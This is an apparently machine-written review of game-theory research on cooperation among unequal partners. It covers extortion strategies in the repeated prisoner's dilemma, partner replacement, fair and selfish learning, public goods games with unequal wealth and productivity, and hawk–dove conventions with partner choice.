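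Colnaghi and colleagues cite the later experiment as a case in which unequal power to punish promotes cooperation. That is true of weak players but not of strong ones, who chose shorter times when their partner was weak. Bone and colleagues think the threat of punishment may have kept weak players cooperative even though actual punishment did not. Punishment was also too mild to deter cheating by someone who wanted to beat their partner, because a player who took the whole bonus and then lost six units to punishment still finished the round one unit ahead.

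Weak players could also avoid a strong partner by sitting out a round, which limited how much strong players could extort from them. They sat out 7% of rounds with strong partners and 1% of rounds with weak ones. In the earlier experiment, where a player who cooperated with a defector lost two units, the figures were 19% and 12%.

Power had different effects in these experiments and in Colnaghi and colleagues' model because it changed different payoffs. In the London experiments, a weak partner could give as much as a strong one, so a strong player could benefit equally from cooperating with either. The power gap affected only how much harm each player could do, which gave weak players an extra reason to cooperate and strong players less to fear from defecting.

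## Extortion by the player with more power

Strong players in the London experiments could punish their partners, but a player can also take the larger share of the gains without punishing anyone. Press and Dyson (2012), in *Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma contains strategies that dominate any evolutionary opponent*, showed that one player in a repeated prisoner's dilemma can fix the relation between the two players' payoffs, whatever the other player does. An extortioner uses this control to gain more than its partner, who still earns most by always cooperating.

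### How one player ties the payoffs together

Press and Dyson use the payoffs T = 5, R = 3, P = 1 and S = 0. Suppose an extortioner wants to gain three times as much as its partner, where a gain is a payoff minus the 1 point each gets when both defect. It only has to remember the last round. To set its chance of cooperating in the next round, it subtracts three times its partner's gain from its own, divides the result by 26, and adds 1 if it has just cooperated.

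| Who cooperated in the last round | Extortioner's gain | Partner's gain | Extortioner's gain minus 3 × partner's | Chance that the extortioner cooperates next |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both | 2 | 2 | −4 | 1 − 4/26 = 11/13 |
| Only the extortioner | −1 | 4 | −13 | 1 − 13/26 = 1/2 |
| Only the partner | 4 | −1 | 7 | 0 + 7/26 = 7/26 |
| Neither | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

In a long game, the extortioner's rate of cooperation can't keep rising or falling, so these adjustments must average zero. Each adjustment is 1/26 of the number in the fourth column, so that number must average zero too. The extortioner's average gain is therefore three times its partner's, no matter how the partner plays or how much it remembers. Dividing by any number from 13 up would work, and a larger number only makes the extortioner react more gradually.

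If the partner always cooperates, the extortioner cooperates in 7 rounds out of 11. The extortioner then averages 3.73 points and the partner 1.91, whereas steady mutual cooperation would give each of them 3. If the partner always defects, both end up with 1. If the extortioner demanded ever larger multiples, its best payoff would approach 4.33, but its partner's would fall towards 1, at which point the partner would have no reason to cooperate.

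The game must also last long enough. The formula in *Expectation-enforcing strategies for repeated games* gives a minimum w of 9/13 for this example, or 3.25 expected rounds. An unequal division is easier to enforce than an equal one. In a symmetric prisoner's dilemma with w below 1, no player can enforce exactly equal payoffs, because the game may end before tit-for-tat can respond to a defection.

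None of this requires power, since either player could use the strategy. If both do, they can get stuck in mutual defection, because neither cooperates after a round in which both defected. The division then depends on which player concedes. Press and Dyson compare this to the ultimatum game. In the example, when a partner returns to constant defection, the partner loses 0.91 points per round and the extortioner loses 2.73. This gives the extortioner a strong reason to demand less, but only if it is paying attention and willing to change its strategy.

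In *Extortion subdues human players but is finally punished in the prisoner's dilemma*, Hilbe, Röhl and Milinski (2014) found that people resisted extortion by refusing to cooperate fully. As a result, extortioners earned less than generous players did, although they still earned more than each of their human partners.

### The power to replace a partner

Resisting extortion is riskier for players whose partner can replace them. Hilbe and colleagues tested this in 2014, in the experiment they published in 2016, with 167 biology students in Kiel and Hamburg. In 17 groups of three, a "double player" played a separate prisoner's dilemma with each of two "single players" for 60 rounds. Another 29 groups had a third single player, who sat out without pay. Every ten rounds, the double player could swap one of the active single players for the inactive one. The payoffs were Press and Dyson's, in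 units of ten cents, and the students didn't know how many rounds they would play.

Hilbe and colleagues counted a double player as an extortioner if that player's cooperation rate was at least 10% lower than the single players'. The most cooperative single player also had to earn more than the least cooperative one, so that single players still benefited from cooperating.

| | Without replacement | With replacement |
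|---|---|---|
| Double players | 17 | 29 |
| Cooperated at least 10% less than their partners | 3 | 15 |
| Made cooperation pay for their partners | 13 | 22 |
| Did both (extortioners) | 1 | 13 |
| Double players' cooperation rate | 38.6% | 45.3% |
| Single players' cooperation rate | 42.4% | 55.2% |
| Double players' payoff per interaction | 20.7 cents | 24.3 cents |
| Single players' payoff per interaction | 18.8 cents | 19.4 cents |

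Extortioners earned more than the other double players in the groups with replacement, averaging 27.1 cents per interaction against 22.1. Their partners averaged 16.1 cents, compared with 22.1 for the partners of non-extortioners. Above the 10 cents that each player earns from mutual defection, extortioners gained about 2.8 times as much as their partners, close to the factor of three in the example. The two players' combined payoff was nearly the same with an extortioner (43.2 cents) as without one (44.2), so extortion mostly moved money from one player to the other.

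Part of this result follows from the definition, because the partner who cooperates less in this game always earns more. The definition does not guarantee the five-cent advantage over other double players. But the students chose whether to extort, so extortioners may have differed from the others in ways that also affected their earnings.

### What the power changed

The power to replace partners raised the share of extortioners from 6% to 45% (p = 0.007). It seems to have done so mainly by changing how the partners behaved. With or without this power, 76% of double players made cooperation profitable. Extortioners cooperated in 37% of rounds, about as often as double players who couldn't replace anyone. But the extortioners' partners cooperated in 59% of rounds, compared with 42% for single players who couldn't be replaced.

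Single players had good reason to keep cooperating, because double players replaced 51% of those who cooperated in half of the rounds or fewer and 17% of those who cooperated more. Only a few single players tried to oppose an extortioner, and they typically soon lost their places. In questionnaires after the game, many of the replaced students seemed to regret how they had played early on.

Extortion was possible in theory even when the double player could not replace a partner. A single player could always secure 10 cents per round by defecting, but equilibria still existed in which the double player earned up to about 43 cents. In practice, only double players with the power to replace a partner ever averaged more than the 30 cents for mutual cooperation, and only some of them did. Replacement reduced the amount a resisting partner could count on from 10 cents to nothing. This suggests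 that power mainly allowed extortion to survive, because partners had too much to lose by resisting.

More power did not always lead to extortion, since 16 of the 29 double players did not extort. It was not necessary for extortion either. In *Extortion strategies resist disciplining when higher competitiveness is rewarded with extra gain* (Becks and Milinski, 2019), students with equal power played 49 rounds in pairs. Without any bonus, half-way generous play was common, with nine players fitting a strategy that lets the partner stay ahead until both cooperate. In other pairs, one or both players could win €10 by earning at least 10% more than their partner, and 19 players behaved like extortioners.

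Partners resisted these players, who still did not become more cooperative. The extortioners earned less from the game itself than generous players did, and came out ahead only because of the bonus. A wish to outdo the partner was therefore enough to start extortion between equals, but not to make it profitable. In Hilbe and colleagues' experiment, extortion was profitable without a bonus.

A player can also gain an advantage by making its intentions visible. In the asymmetric game in *Human players manage to extort more than the mutual cooperation payoff*, mutual cooperation gives Player 1 the best payoff she can hope for, while Player 2 can aim for more than that outcome gives him. An extortionate Player 2 who cooperated often enough received more cooperation when Player 1 could see his chosen probability of cooperating than when she could see only his actions. A visible probability works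 like an offer in the ultimatum game, since Player 1 knows what share she is accepting.

### When selfish learning loses

Extortion works best on a partner who changes strategy whenever this raises its own payoff. Press and Dyson simulated such a partner facing an extortioner who demanded a gain five times the partner's. In all ten runs they show, the extortioner ended up with the maximum, 3.94 points, and the partner with 1.59.

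McAvoy, Kates-Harbeck and colleagues (2021), in *Evolutionary instability of selfish learning in repeated games*, asked whether selfish learning benefits even the learner. They simulated pairs in a donation game in which a player who helps loses 1 and the partner gains 2. Each player started with a random strategy and repeatedly considered small changes to it. When both players accepted only changes that raised their own payoff, about 6% of pairs ended in mutual cooperation, and most of the rest in mutual defection. *Multi-Agent Learning of Reactive Strategies in Iterated Games* (2026) cites several studies in which other learning agents also often failed to cooperate.

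McAvoy and colleagues compared selfish learners with learners who pursue fairness and efficiency. A learner of the second kind tends to accept changes that bring the two players' payoffs closer when they are far apart, and changes that raise their total when they are nearly equal. Most pairs with one such learner reached cooperation. Under mutual defection, payoffs are equal but low, so this learner begins to cooperate occasionally, even though doing so lowers its own payoff. If it cooperates more after its partner has cooperated, a selfish partner can gain by cooperating too.

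Learners need to aim for both a high total payoff and fairness. Those aiming only for a high total ended up cooperating with partners who defected, and those aiming only for fairness reached equal but low payoffs. Combining fairness with selfishness did little better than selfishness alone.

McAvoy and colleagues then let the two ways of learning compete in a population, with the more profitable one spreading. If players had fewer than about 20 chances to revise their strategies, selfish learning won, because trying to start cooperation lowers a player's payoff at first. With more than about 60 chances, fair and efficient learning took over even when only one learner in a thousand used it at the start. In between, the outcome depended on which was more common at the start.

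Selfish learning was also unstable in the other versions of the prisoner's dilemma studied and in the stag hunt, given enough time. It could survive in snowdrift games where taking turns gives a higher payoff than mutual cooperation. Two selfish learners already reach a high total payoff there, though they may divide it unequally. The simulations show that one particular alternative can displace selfish learning, but not how that alternative would do against other ways of learning.

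McAvoy and colleagues also reanalysed an experiment in which people unknowingly played against computer programs. Always cooperating would have earned them the most against both an extortionate and a generous program. Their cooperation rate rose from 31% to 85% against the generous program, but only to 33% against the extortionate one. The difference disappeared when people knew that they were playing a program. McAvoy and colleagues attribute the refusal to cooperate with the extortionate program to a concern for fairness. People may also have hoped to make their partner relent, which would be pointless against a program.

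Learners can be unequal in how strongly they respond to payoffs. *Evolution of noisy learning in games* (Couto, Santos and Hilbe, 2025) paired a responsive learner with a more erratic one. In the prisoner's dilemma, the responsive learner defected more often and earned more. In one snowdrift game, the erratic learner earned more. When the erratic learner was doing all the work, it often stopped by chance, which gave its responsive partner an incentive to take over. Once the partner was doing the work, the erratic learner was less likely to give up its advantage because it had more to lose. Responding quickly to incentives can be a weakness in bargaining, as it is against an extortioner.

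Two extortioners who keep learning can also end up cooperating. In *Multi-agent cooperation through in-context co-player inference*, Weis, Wołczyk and colleagues (2026) trained AI agents to play 100-round prisoner's dilemmas. They first trained an agent to adapt to many different partners within a game, and a second agent then learned to extort it. When they trained two extorting agents against each other, each pushed the other towards cooperation. That result depends on each agent putting pressure on the other, and a large difference in power could remove the pressure on one of them.

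### Equal payoffs or proportional gains

McAvoy and colleagues' fair learners try to make payoffs equal. This goal is compatible with full cooperation in a symmetric game, but can conflict with it in an unequal pair. *Expectation-enforcing strategies for repeated games* illustrates this with an asymmetric donation game, similar to the strong–weak game. Helping lowers the helper's payoff by 1 and raises the partner's by 3 if the helper is the stronger player, or by 2 if the helper is the weaker one. If both always help, the stronger player gains 1 per round and the weaker gains 2.

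Proportional fairness would preserve this one-to-two ratio, while equality would give both players the same gain. The stronger player can aim for either by choosing how often to return help and never helping after a defection. The table also includes an extortionate target. Its results are for a weaker player who always helps.

| Stronger player's target | Help it gives for each act of help received | Stronger player's gain | Weaker player's gain | Total | Lowest w needed to enforce it |
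|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Proportional gains | 1 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 1 |
| Equal gains | 3/4 | 1.25 | 1.25 | 2.5 | 3/4 |
| Three times the partner's gain | 1/2 | 1.5 | 0.5 | 2 | 1/2 |

Tit-for-tat enforces proportional gains, but only in a game that never ends. Enforcing equal gains requires a game with an expected length of four rounds, and extortion requires only two. However, with each step away from proportional gains, the pair exchange less of the help that they could have.

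To enforce equality here, the stronger player has to withhold a quarter of the help that a fully cooperative partner has earned. That player would then meet both of Hilbe and colleagues' criteria for an extortioner, even though the two players gain the same amount.

The weaker player cannot enforce equal gains, because it would have to give four acts of help for every three it received, which is impossible when the stronger player helps in every round. It can enforce proportional gains by playing tit-for-tat in an endless game, but those already favour the weaker player. Only the stronger player can choose between the two standards, and it does better when gains are equal.

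## Public goods among people of unequal wealth and productivity

The partners in the strong–weak game differed in only one respect. Real partners often differ in several, and one difference can offset another. Hauser, Hilbe and colleagues (2019) showed this in *Social dilemmas among unequals* with a public goods game, in which people decide how much of their money to put into a common pot that benefits everyone. If some people's contributions do more good than others', dividing the money unequally can make cooperation easier to sustain than dividing it equally.

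### When everyone contributes everything

In each round, player i receives an endowment eᵢ, contributes any fraction of it, and keeps the rest. The game multiplies each contribution by the contributor's productivity, rᵢ, and divides the total equally among all n players. Every productivity is between 1 and n, so a contributed token is worth more than one token to the group but returns less than one to the contributor.

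Full cooperation means that all players contribute their whole endowment in every round. Hauser and colleagues prove that it is feasible exactly when Grim is an equilibrium, which requires, for every player i with an endowment,

**(w/n) × (sum of rⱼeⱼ over the other players) ≥ (1 − rᵢ/n)eᵢ**

In each round, the left side is w times what the others' contributions bring player i, and the right side is what player i saves by contributing nothing. With two players, this is the rule for the donation game that w must be at least a player's cost divided by the benefit its partner gives.

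Suppose two players have productivities of 1.9 and 1.3. The more productive player loses 0.05 for each token contributed and gives the partner 0.95. The less productive player loses 0.35 per token and gives the partner 0.65. The table shows what happens when they divide 100 tokens per round in different ways.

| More productive player's tokens | Less productive player's tokens | More productive player needs w of at least | Less productive player needs w of at least | Full cooperation needs w of at least |
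|---|---|---|---|---|
| 25 | 75 | 0.03 | 1.11 | never feasible |
| 50 | 50 | 0.08 | 0.37 | 0.37 |
| 69 | 31 | 0.17 | 0.17 | 0.17 |
| 75 | 25 | 0.23 | 0.12 | 0.23 |
| 90 | 10 | 0.69 | 0.04 | 0.69 |
| 95 | 5 | 1.46 | 0.02 | never feasible |

With equal endowments, the less productive player is the one more tempted to stop, because contributing costs it seven times as much per token. Moving tokens to the more productive player reduces this temptation in two ways. The less productive player has less to withhold, and it has more to lose if its partner stops contributing. But each move also gives the more productive player more to withhold and less to lose. The best division is the one at which both players have the same threshold:

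**e₁/e₂ = √[r₂(2 − r₂) / (r₁(2 − r₁))]**

This gives the more productive player about 2.2 times as much as its partner and lowers the threshold from 0.37 to 0.17. The formula gives equally productive players equal endowments.

Giving more tokens to the more productive player also makes the pot larger. If both players contribute everything, 100 tokens become 160 when each starts with 50, but 175 when the more productive player starts with 75. Since the game divides the pot equally, the less productive player can gain from starting with fewer tokens, ending with 87.5 instead of 80.

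Hauser and colleagues give a more extreme example with three players, whose productivities are 2.9, 1.5 and 1.1. With equal endowments, full cooperation is feasible only if w is at least 0.43. At w = 0.3, it is still feasible if the most productive player gets four fifths of the endowment, the next gets one fifth and the least productive gets nothing. At w = 0.5, both divisions make full cooperation feasible, but the unequal one gives every player, including the one who starts with nothing, 87 tokens per 100 in the group's endowment, compared with 61 under the equal one.

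### The online experiment

Hauser and colleagues tested the two-player game with 436 people recruited on Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online labour market. They randomly assigned pairs to five treatments. In "aligned" inequality, the more productive player had the larger endowment, and in "misaligned" inequality the less productive player did. Both players knew all the endowments and productivities and could contribute any whole number of tokens. Each pair played at least 20 rounds, after which each round had a 50% chance of being followed by another. 203 pairs finished.

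The surplus in the table is the number of tokens a pair gained per round above the 100 it started with.

| Treatment | Endowments | Productivities | Pairs | Share of endowment contributed | Surplus |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full equality | 50 and 50 | 1.6 and 1.6 | 42 | 72.2% | 43.3 |
| Endowment inequality | 75 and 25 | 1.6 and 1.6 | 42 | 49.0% | 29.4 |
| Productivity inequality | 50 and 50 | 1.9 and 1.3 | 40 | 72.8% | 43.8 |
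| Aligned inequality | 75 and 25 | 1.9 and 1.3 | 39 | 73.5% | 55.1 |
| Misaligned inequality | 25 and 75 | 1.9 and 1.3 | 40 | 45.5% | 23.1 |

Unequal endowments reduced contributions by about a third when the players were equally productive (p = 0.005). When productivities differed, the effect depended on which player had the larger endowment. Aligned pairs, in which the more productive player had more, contributed as much as pairs with equal endowments. Misaligned pairs, in which the less productive player had more, contributed far less than either (p < 0.001). These differences remained significant after correction for multiple tests.

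Aligned inequality produced the largest surplus because more of the contributed tokens came from the more productive player, not because people contributed a larger share. Its lower threshold for cooperation had little chance to affect the result, because with at least 20 rounds to play, pairs with equal endowments were also well above their own threshold.

The threshold for Grim doesn't explain why endowment inequality did so much damage, because it is 0.75 in that treatment and players were certain of another round for most of the game. A milder strategy, win-stay, lose-shift, predicts better. A player using it contributes everything in the first round and after any round in which all players gave the same fraction of their endowment, and otherwise contributes nothing. If one of two such players withholds by mistake, both contribute nothing in the next round and then return to full contributions.

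Since the punishment lasts only one round, it deters a player from withholding only if the player expects to lose more in that round than it saved by withholding. The next table shows the results of this test for the five treatments. The two figures in each column are in the same order as the endowments in the previous table.

| Treatment | Gain from full cooperation | Saving from withholding once | Lowest w for Grim | Lowest w for win-stay, lose-shift |
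|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full equality | 30 and 30 | 10 and 10 | 0.25 | 0.33 |
| Endowment inequality | 5 and 55 | 15 and 5 | 0.75 | never |
| Productivity inequality | 30 and 30 | 2.5 and 17.5 | 0.37 | 0.58 |
| Aligned inequality | 12.5 and 62.5 | 3.75 and 8.75 | 0.23 | 0.30 |
| Misaligned inequality | 47.5 and −2.5 | 1.25 and 26.25 | never | never |

Win-stay, lose-shift can sustain cooperation in exactly the three treatments where people contributed more than 70%. In simulations with occasional mistakes, Hauser and colleagues also found high cooperation only where this strategy was an equilibrium. The match doesn't prove that people used the strategy, because they could contribute partial amounts and may have cared about fairness.

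An earlier experiment by van Gerwen, Buskens and van der Lippe found that it made no difference whether more skilled or less skilled players received training that raised their productivity. The experiment had six rounds, which the players knew, and Hauser and colleagues suggest that this was too few for reciprocity to develop. Players also learned that the training was a gift from their employer, which may have made the recipients more generous.

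### Matching fractions or matching tokens

Under aligned inequality, most players with 75 tokens matched the fraction their partner gave. If the partner contributed all 25 tokens, the richer player contributed all 75. On average, the two gave 73.4% and 73.8% of their endowments. These contributions gained the richer player only 9 tokens per round and the partner 46, but the richer player still ended with more, 84 tokens to 71.

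If both players contribute everything in this game, they finish with the same amount whatever they started with. This would satisfy a player who wanted equal final payoffs, but not one who wanted equal gains. A dislike of unequal final payoffs may therefore support full contributions from the richer player. It has the opposite effect when the player who gains less from cooperation also started with less.

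Under misaligned inequality, the richer player contributed 39.7% on average and the poorer one 62.9%. Hauser and colleagues counted a contribution as reciprocal if it matched or exceeded the fraction the partner had given in the previous round. By this measure, the poorer players reciprocated in 85.9% of rounds and the richer ones in 44.9%.

That makes the richer players look less cooperative than many of them were, since a rich player who matched 25 tokens with 25 tokens would count as failing to reciprocate. In 12.4% of rounds, both players contributed exactly 25 tokens, which was all the poorer player had and a third of what the richer player had. Each then gained 15 tokens. If both had given everything, the richer player would have finished with 72.5 tokens, 2.5 fewer than if neither had contributed. Matching token for token is therefore a sensible form of partial cooperation, and it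 is an equilibrium whenever w is at least 0.37, although it leaves 50 of the richer player's tokens out of the public good in every round.

Contributions in this treatment started low, averaging 50% in the first five rounds and 44% in the last five, a decline that could be due to chance. Endowment inequality alone produced a clearer decline, from 54% to 44%.

Other experiments also suggest that richer players, rather than poorer ones, contribute less in mixed groups. Hargreaves Heap, Ramalingam and Stoddard gave members of three-person groups 20, 50 or 80 tokens. Players with 20 or 50 behaved the same in equal and mixed groups, but those with 80 contributed less when their partners were poorer.

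Wang, Hilbe and Zhang (2026), in *The dynamics of cooperation in asymmetric public goods games*, repeated the five treatments in person with 550 students in Beijing. Contributions were again highest (about 70%) under full equality, productivity inequality and aligned inequality, and lowest (about 55%) under misaligned inequality. Aligned inequality again produced the largest surplus. Both players contributed everything in 43.5% of rounds when inequality was aligned, 26.1% when only endowments differed and 18.3% when inequality was misaligned.

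The researchers also tested groups of four, with two players of each type. Aligned groups still had the largest surplus, but this time misaligned groups contributed about as much as the others. In both experiments, money produced less when the less productive players held most of it, but the effect of this distribution on people's willingness to contribute seems to depend on group size.

To see what might drive these choices, Wang and colleagues simulated players who responded to each other's contributions and disliked unequal ones. The simulations of pairs fitted the data best when players disliked giving different fractions but did not mind giving different numbers of tokens. Without reciprocity, a dislike of inequality could not explain the high contributions.

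### The best degree of inequality

The division that makes cooperation easiest to sustain usually differs from the one that produces the most. Hübner, Staab and colleagues (2024) compare the two in *Efficiency and resilience of cooperation in asymmetric social dilemmas*. The most resilient division allows full cooperation at the lowest possible w. The most efficient one produces the largest total at a given w, provided that full cooperation remains an equilibrium. Both give more to more productive players, but the paper proves that the efficient division is more unequal except when w is at the lowest value that allows full cooperation, where the two coincide. If all players are equally productive, every division that allows full cooperation is equally efficient.

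For two players, the efficient division gives the more productive one wr₂/(2 − r₁) times as much as the other. With productivities of 1.9 and 1.3 and w = 0.5, that is 6.5 times as much, or 87 tokens out of 100. The pair then produces 182 tokens, compared with 171 under the most resilient division. But under the efficient division, full cooperation stops being an equilibrium if w falls at all below 0.5, whereas the most resilient division can support it down to 0.17.

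Hübner and colleagues also simulated pairs with these productivities who learned by trying new strategies and sometimes made mistakes. When about 4% of moves were mistakes, the total was highest if the more productive player had 79% of the endowment. This share is between the resilient share of 69% and the efficient share, and close to the 75% in the online experiment. Under noisier conditions, shares nearer the resilient one tended to do better.

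Larger groups need more equal endowments to be resilient. The table shows three of Hübner and colleagues' examples, with the last column calculated from their condition.

| Players | Productivities | Lowest possible w | Largest endowment compared with the smallest |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 1.6, 1.3 and 1.1 | 0.62 | 8% larger |
| 3 | 2.999, 2.699 and 2.499 | 0.005 | More than 30 times as large |
| 6 | 2.999, 2.699 and 2.499, two players each | 0.24 | 10% larger |

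The difference between the most and least productive player is the same in every row, but the amount of each token that returns to its contributor changes. In a group of three, a player with a productivity of 2.999 gets back almost the whole token, so they have practically no reason to withhold it and can safely hold most of the money. In a group of six, the same player gets back only half. As a group grows and productivities stay the same, each player's own return approaches zero, everyone faces nearly the same cost of contributing, and the most resilient division of the money becomes closer to equal.

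*Fostering Sustainable Cooperation through Strategic Resource Allocation and Utilization on Social Networks* (2025) extends the comparison to people who play several games at once. In networks of three to six people, where every possible group of three played a game, equal endowments again worked best when people were equally productive, and unequal endowments worked better when their productivities differed.

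### When people expect different contributions

These results apply when every additional token adds the same amount to the pot. But some public goods, such as a flood wall, are worth little or nothing until contributions reach a threshold. Wang, Couto and colleagues (2023), in *Cooperation and coordination in heterogeneous populations*, studied such a game with 558 people, who played 20 rounds with one partner, then switched roles and played 20 with another. If the two players' contributions, weighted by productivity, reached the threshold, both received a fixed reward. Otherwise, they lost whatever they had contributed. They could just reach the threshold if each gave half of their endowment.

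Reaching the threshold can be an equilibrium even in a single round, because a player whose contribution is needed loses the reward by withholding it. The difficulty is agreeing on how much each player gives. In Wang and colleagues' version of the game, the players have endowments of 36 and 12 tokens, and each receives a reward of 20 if they reach the threshold. If they are equally productive, they must contribute 24 tokens in total to reach it.

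| Richer player gives | Poorer player gives | Threshold reached? | Richer player ends with | Poorer player ends with |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 18 (half) | 6 (half) | Yes | 38 | 26 |
| 12 (a third) | 12 (everything) | Yes | 44 | 20 |
| 12 | 6 | No | 24 | 6 |
| 18 | 12 | Yes, with 6 tokens wasted | 38 | 20 |
| 0 | 0 | No | 36 | 12 |

The richer player does better if both give the same number of tokens, and the poorer player does better if both give the same fraction of their tokens. If each follows the rule that suits them, they miss the threshold and both end up with less than they started with. Equally rich players don't have this problem because the two rules require the same contributions.

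In the 2023 experiment, pairs reached the threshold about 90% of the time under full equality and also when only their productivities differed. Pairs with unequal endowments succeeded less often, especially in the early rounds, and often needed many rounds to learn to coordinate. About a quarter of these pairs settled on each giving half. Others gave equal numbers of tokens, gave nothing or fell somewhere in between. In most failures, either the richer player gave less than half or both did.

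When Wang and colleagues asked the players afterwards what would be fair, the most common answer was that everyone should contribute an equal fraction of their wealth. Players therefore disagreed more in what they did than in what they said, perhaps because some richer players followed the rule that favoured them. The results were similar whether the richer player had two or three times as much. A small inequality may be enough to create two competing rules, and a larger one doesn't create more.

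Pairs with unequal productivities would have earned the most in total if the more productive player had made all the contributions. Instead, the two usually settled on contributing equal amounts. Wang and colleagues think people may reject the most efficient outcome when it leads to unequal payoffs.

The 2026 experiment reused the data on full equality, endowment inequality and productivity inequality, and added pairs with aligned and misaligned inequality. Giving the more productive player more money did not help in the threshold game. All three treatments with unequal endowments had lower success rates and surpluses than the two with equal endowments. In groups of four, aligned and misaligned inequality again reduced the surplus, and success rates stayed low throughout. Reciprocity had little influence in the threshold game, although it supported aligned pairs when returns were proportional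 to contributions. If one player gave more, the other could often give less and the threshold would still be met.

### How much inequality is too much

Extreme inequality in wealth always harms cooperation. Hauser and colleagues prove that if one player holds nearly everything, no w below 1 makes full cooperation feasible, because the others have too little to withhold if that player stops contributing. The proof covers any public goods game in which payoffs change without sudden jumps and each contribution costs the contributor but benefits everyone else and the group as a whole. In the linear game with two players whose productivity is 1.6, the limit on either player's share is 80% of the total endowment. With productivities of 1.9 and 1.3, full cooperation is feasible when the more productive player holds between about 27% and 93%, if w is high enough.

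Moderate inequality in endowments is harmful in a linear public goods game when the players differ in no other way. It need not be harmful when the richer player is also more productive, and can even make cooperation possible in partnerships that would be too short to sustain cooperation with equal endowments.

Even beyond these limits, players can cooperate partially. Hübner and colleagues show that the condition for equilibrium applies to what players contribute, not only to what they own. If the more productive player has 95 tokens and its partner has 5, full cooperation is impossible. But at w = 0.9, the richer player can still contribute up to 58 tokens per round in equilibrium while its partner contributes all 5. Extreme inequality therefore reduces the share of its wealth that the group contributes, but not necessarily to zero.

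A division of endowments that supports cooperation may still be unacceptable to some players. When the pot is shared equally, the poorer player often gains from starting with less. Hauser and colleagues give an example with unequal shares, in which the first of three players loses. Each player has a productivity of 1.5, and they receive 10%, 30% and 60% of the pot. At w = 0.5, full cooperation isn't possible with equal endowments, but it is possible if the players start with nothing, one fifth and four fifths of the total. The first player would then receive 15 tokens for every 100 in the group's endowment, compared with 33 under equal endowments and no cooperation.

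## Dominant individuals when partners can be chosen

The players in these public goods games could not choose their partners, and in the extortion experiment only the double player could replace a partner. Foley, Smead and colleagues (2021), in *Avoiding the bullies*, simulated a population in which everyone could choose whom to visit. The most dominant individuals lost their visitors, and most of the others kept cooperating.

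### A game of conflict with ranks

Two individuals meet over a resource, and each chooses an aggressive strategy, hawk, or a deferential one, dove. Biologists call this the hawk–dove game, and its payoffs have the same order as those of the snowdrift game. Every individual also has a rank from 1 (the strongest) to 20. When two hawks fight, the higher-ranked one always wins, however close their ranks. These are the payoffs to the individual choosing the row:

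| | Partner plays hawk | Partner plays dove |
|---|---|---|
| **Hawk** | f if it outranks its partner, 0 if not | 1 |
| **Dove** | 0.4 | 0.6 |

The winner's payoff, f, measures power asymmetry. Rank makes no difference when f = 0, while at f = 1 a strong individual gains as much from a partner who fights as from one who gives way.

Without rank differences, the best reply to a hawk is dove and the best reply to a dove is hawk. If everyone plays hawk half the time, a quarter of meetings are fights and the average payoff is 0.5. Each meeting has a host and a visitor, so a convention based on these roles can prevent the fights. Under the ownership convention, the host plays hawk and the visitor plays dove, and the host–guest convention is the reverse.

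Either way, one individual gets 1 and the other gets 0.4. An individual that hosts as often as it visits averages 0.7, which is more than the 0.6 it would get if everyone always played dove. The convention works like reciprocal sharing across a whole population, because a host that gives way now gets its turn when it visits, usually with a different partner.

Individuals learn the game by trial and error. In every round, each individual visits one other. Each keeps scores for hawk and dove as a host, and separate scores as a visitor. It usually chooses an action with a probability proportional to that action's score, but occasionally chooses at random. It then adds the payoff to the score of the action it chose. Old scores shrink by 1% at each update. Foley and colleagues ran each simulation for a million rounds and averaged the results over 200 runs.

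### Random meetings create different games

Against a dove, hawk always pays more. Against a hawk, dove pays 0.4, and the value of fighting depends on rank. In a population of N, an individual of rank i outranks a random partner with probability R = 1 − (i − 1)/(N − 1). Hawk is therefore its better choice, whatever its partners do, when

**R × f > 0.4**

The top-ranked individual outranks everyone, so R = 1 and the critical asymmetry is f = 0.4, the payoff for giving way to a hawk. This value does not depend on population size. Below it, even the top-ranked individual does better by giving way to a hawk than by fighting. Above it, individuals of different rank in effect play different games. At f = 0.6, for example, the seventh-ranked individual expects 0.41 from a fight with a random partner and never has a reason to give way. The eighth expects 0.38, so its best choice depends on what its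 partner is likely to do. The lowest-ranked individual gets nothing from any fight.

Setting R × f equal to 0.4 and solving for rank gives the last rank at which hawk is always at least as good as dove: 1 + (N − 1)(1 − 0.4/f). The table shows the formula's results for a population of 20.

| f | Ranks with no reason to give way | Their share of the lowest-ranked individual's possible partners |
|---|---|---|
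| Below 0.4 | None | 0 |
| 0.5 | 1 to 4 | 21% |
| 0.6 | 1 to 7 | 37% |
| 0.7 | 1 to 9 | 47% |
| 0.76 | 1 to 10 | 53% |
| 0.9 | 1 to 11 | 58% |

A convention can survive a few bullies (individuals who play hawk both at home and away). Under the host–guest convention, the lowest-ranked visitor plays hawk, getting 1 from an ordinary host and 0 from a bully. If it played dove, it would get 0.6 and 0.4 respectively. It should therefore keep playing hawk as long as fewer than half of its hosts are bullies. The proportion of bullies passes one half at f = 0.76. In the simulations, the convention collapsed slightly earlier, near f = 0.7. The higher-ranked half of the population then played hawk everywhere, and the lower-ranked half played dove everywhere.

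### How bullies lose their visitors

In the second version of the model, individuals also keep a score for each possible host and visit more often where they have earned more. They can't refuse visitors, and they use the same visiting strategy with every host. Bullies become isolated in several steps:

1. At first, everyone visits at random and plays hawk about half the time. A visitor who plays hawk gets 1 from a host who gives way, f from a weaker host who fights and 0 from a stronger host who fights.
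2. Visitors return to the hosts who brought them the most. Weak or deferential hosts gain visitors, and strong, aggressive hosts lose them.
3. Low-ranked hosts mostly receive stronger visitors who play hawk. They learn to give way, because this earns them 0.4 and resistance earns them nothing. After about 5,000 rounds, a few of these hosts have become hubs with a great many visitors.
4. As more hosts learn to give way, visitors no longer need the hubs and spread out again.
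5. A few top-ranked individuals still play hawk at home. Visitors get nothing there, so they stop coming.

Bullies made up at most about 20% of the population, at f = 0.7. The rest followed the host–guest convention, which survived at every value of f. At f = 0.9 the share of bullies fell to about 15%, because a very strong individual gains almost as much by fighting a host as by visiting one who gives way, so it stops choosing among hosts. Other high-ranking individuals then receive visits from someone they can't beat, which gives them a reason to play dove at home.

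The ownership convention disappears once f passes 0.4 because it requires visitors to give way, and almost everyone can find a weaker host to challenge. Foley, Forber and colleagues (2018) had already found, in *Conflict and Convention in Dynamic Networks*, that partner choice favours the host–guest convention even among equals. Any host who begins to give way attracts visitors, who then learn to play hawk. With random meetings and equal payoffs, each convention emerged about half the time. Foley, Forber and colleagues therefore doubt that convention is the main reason ownership is so common in nature, as Leimar and McNamara did for butterflies.

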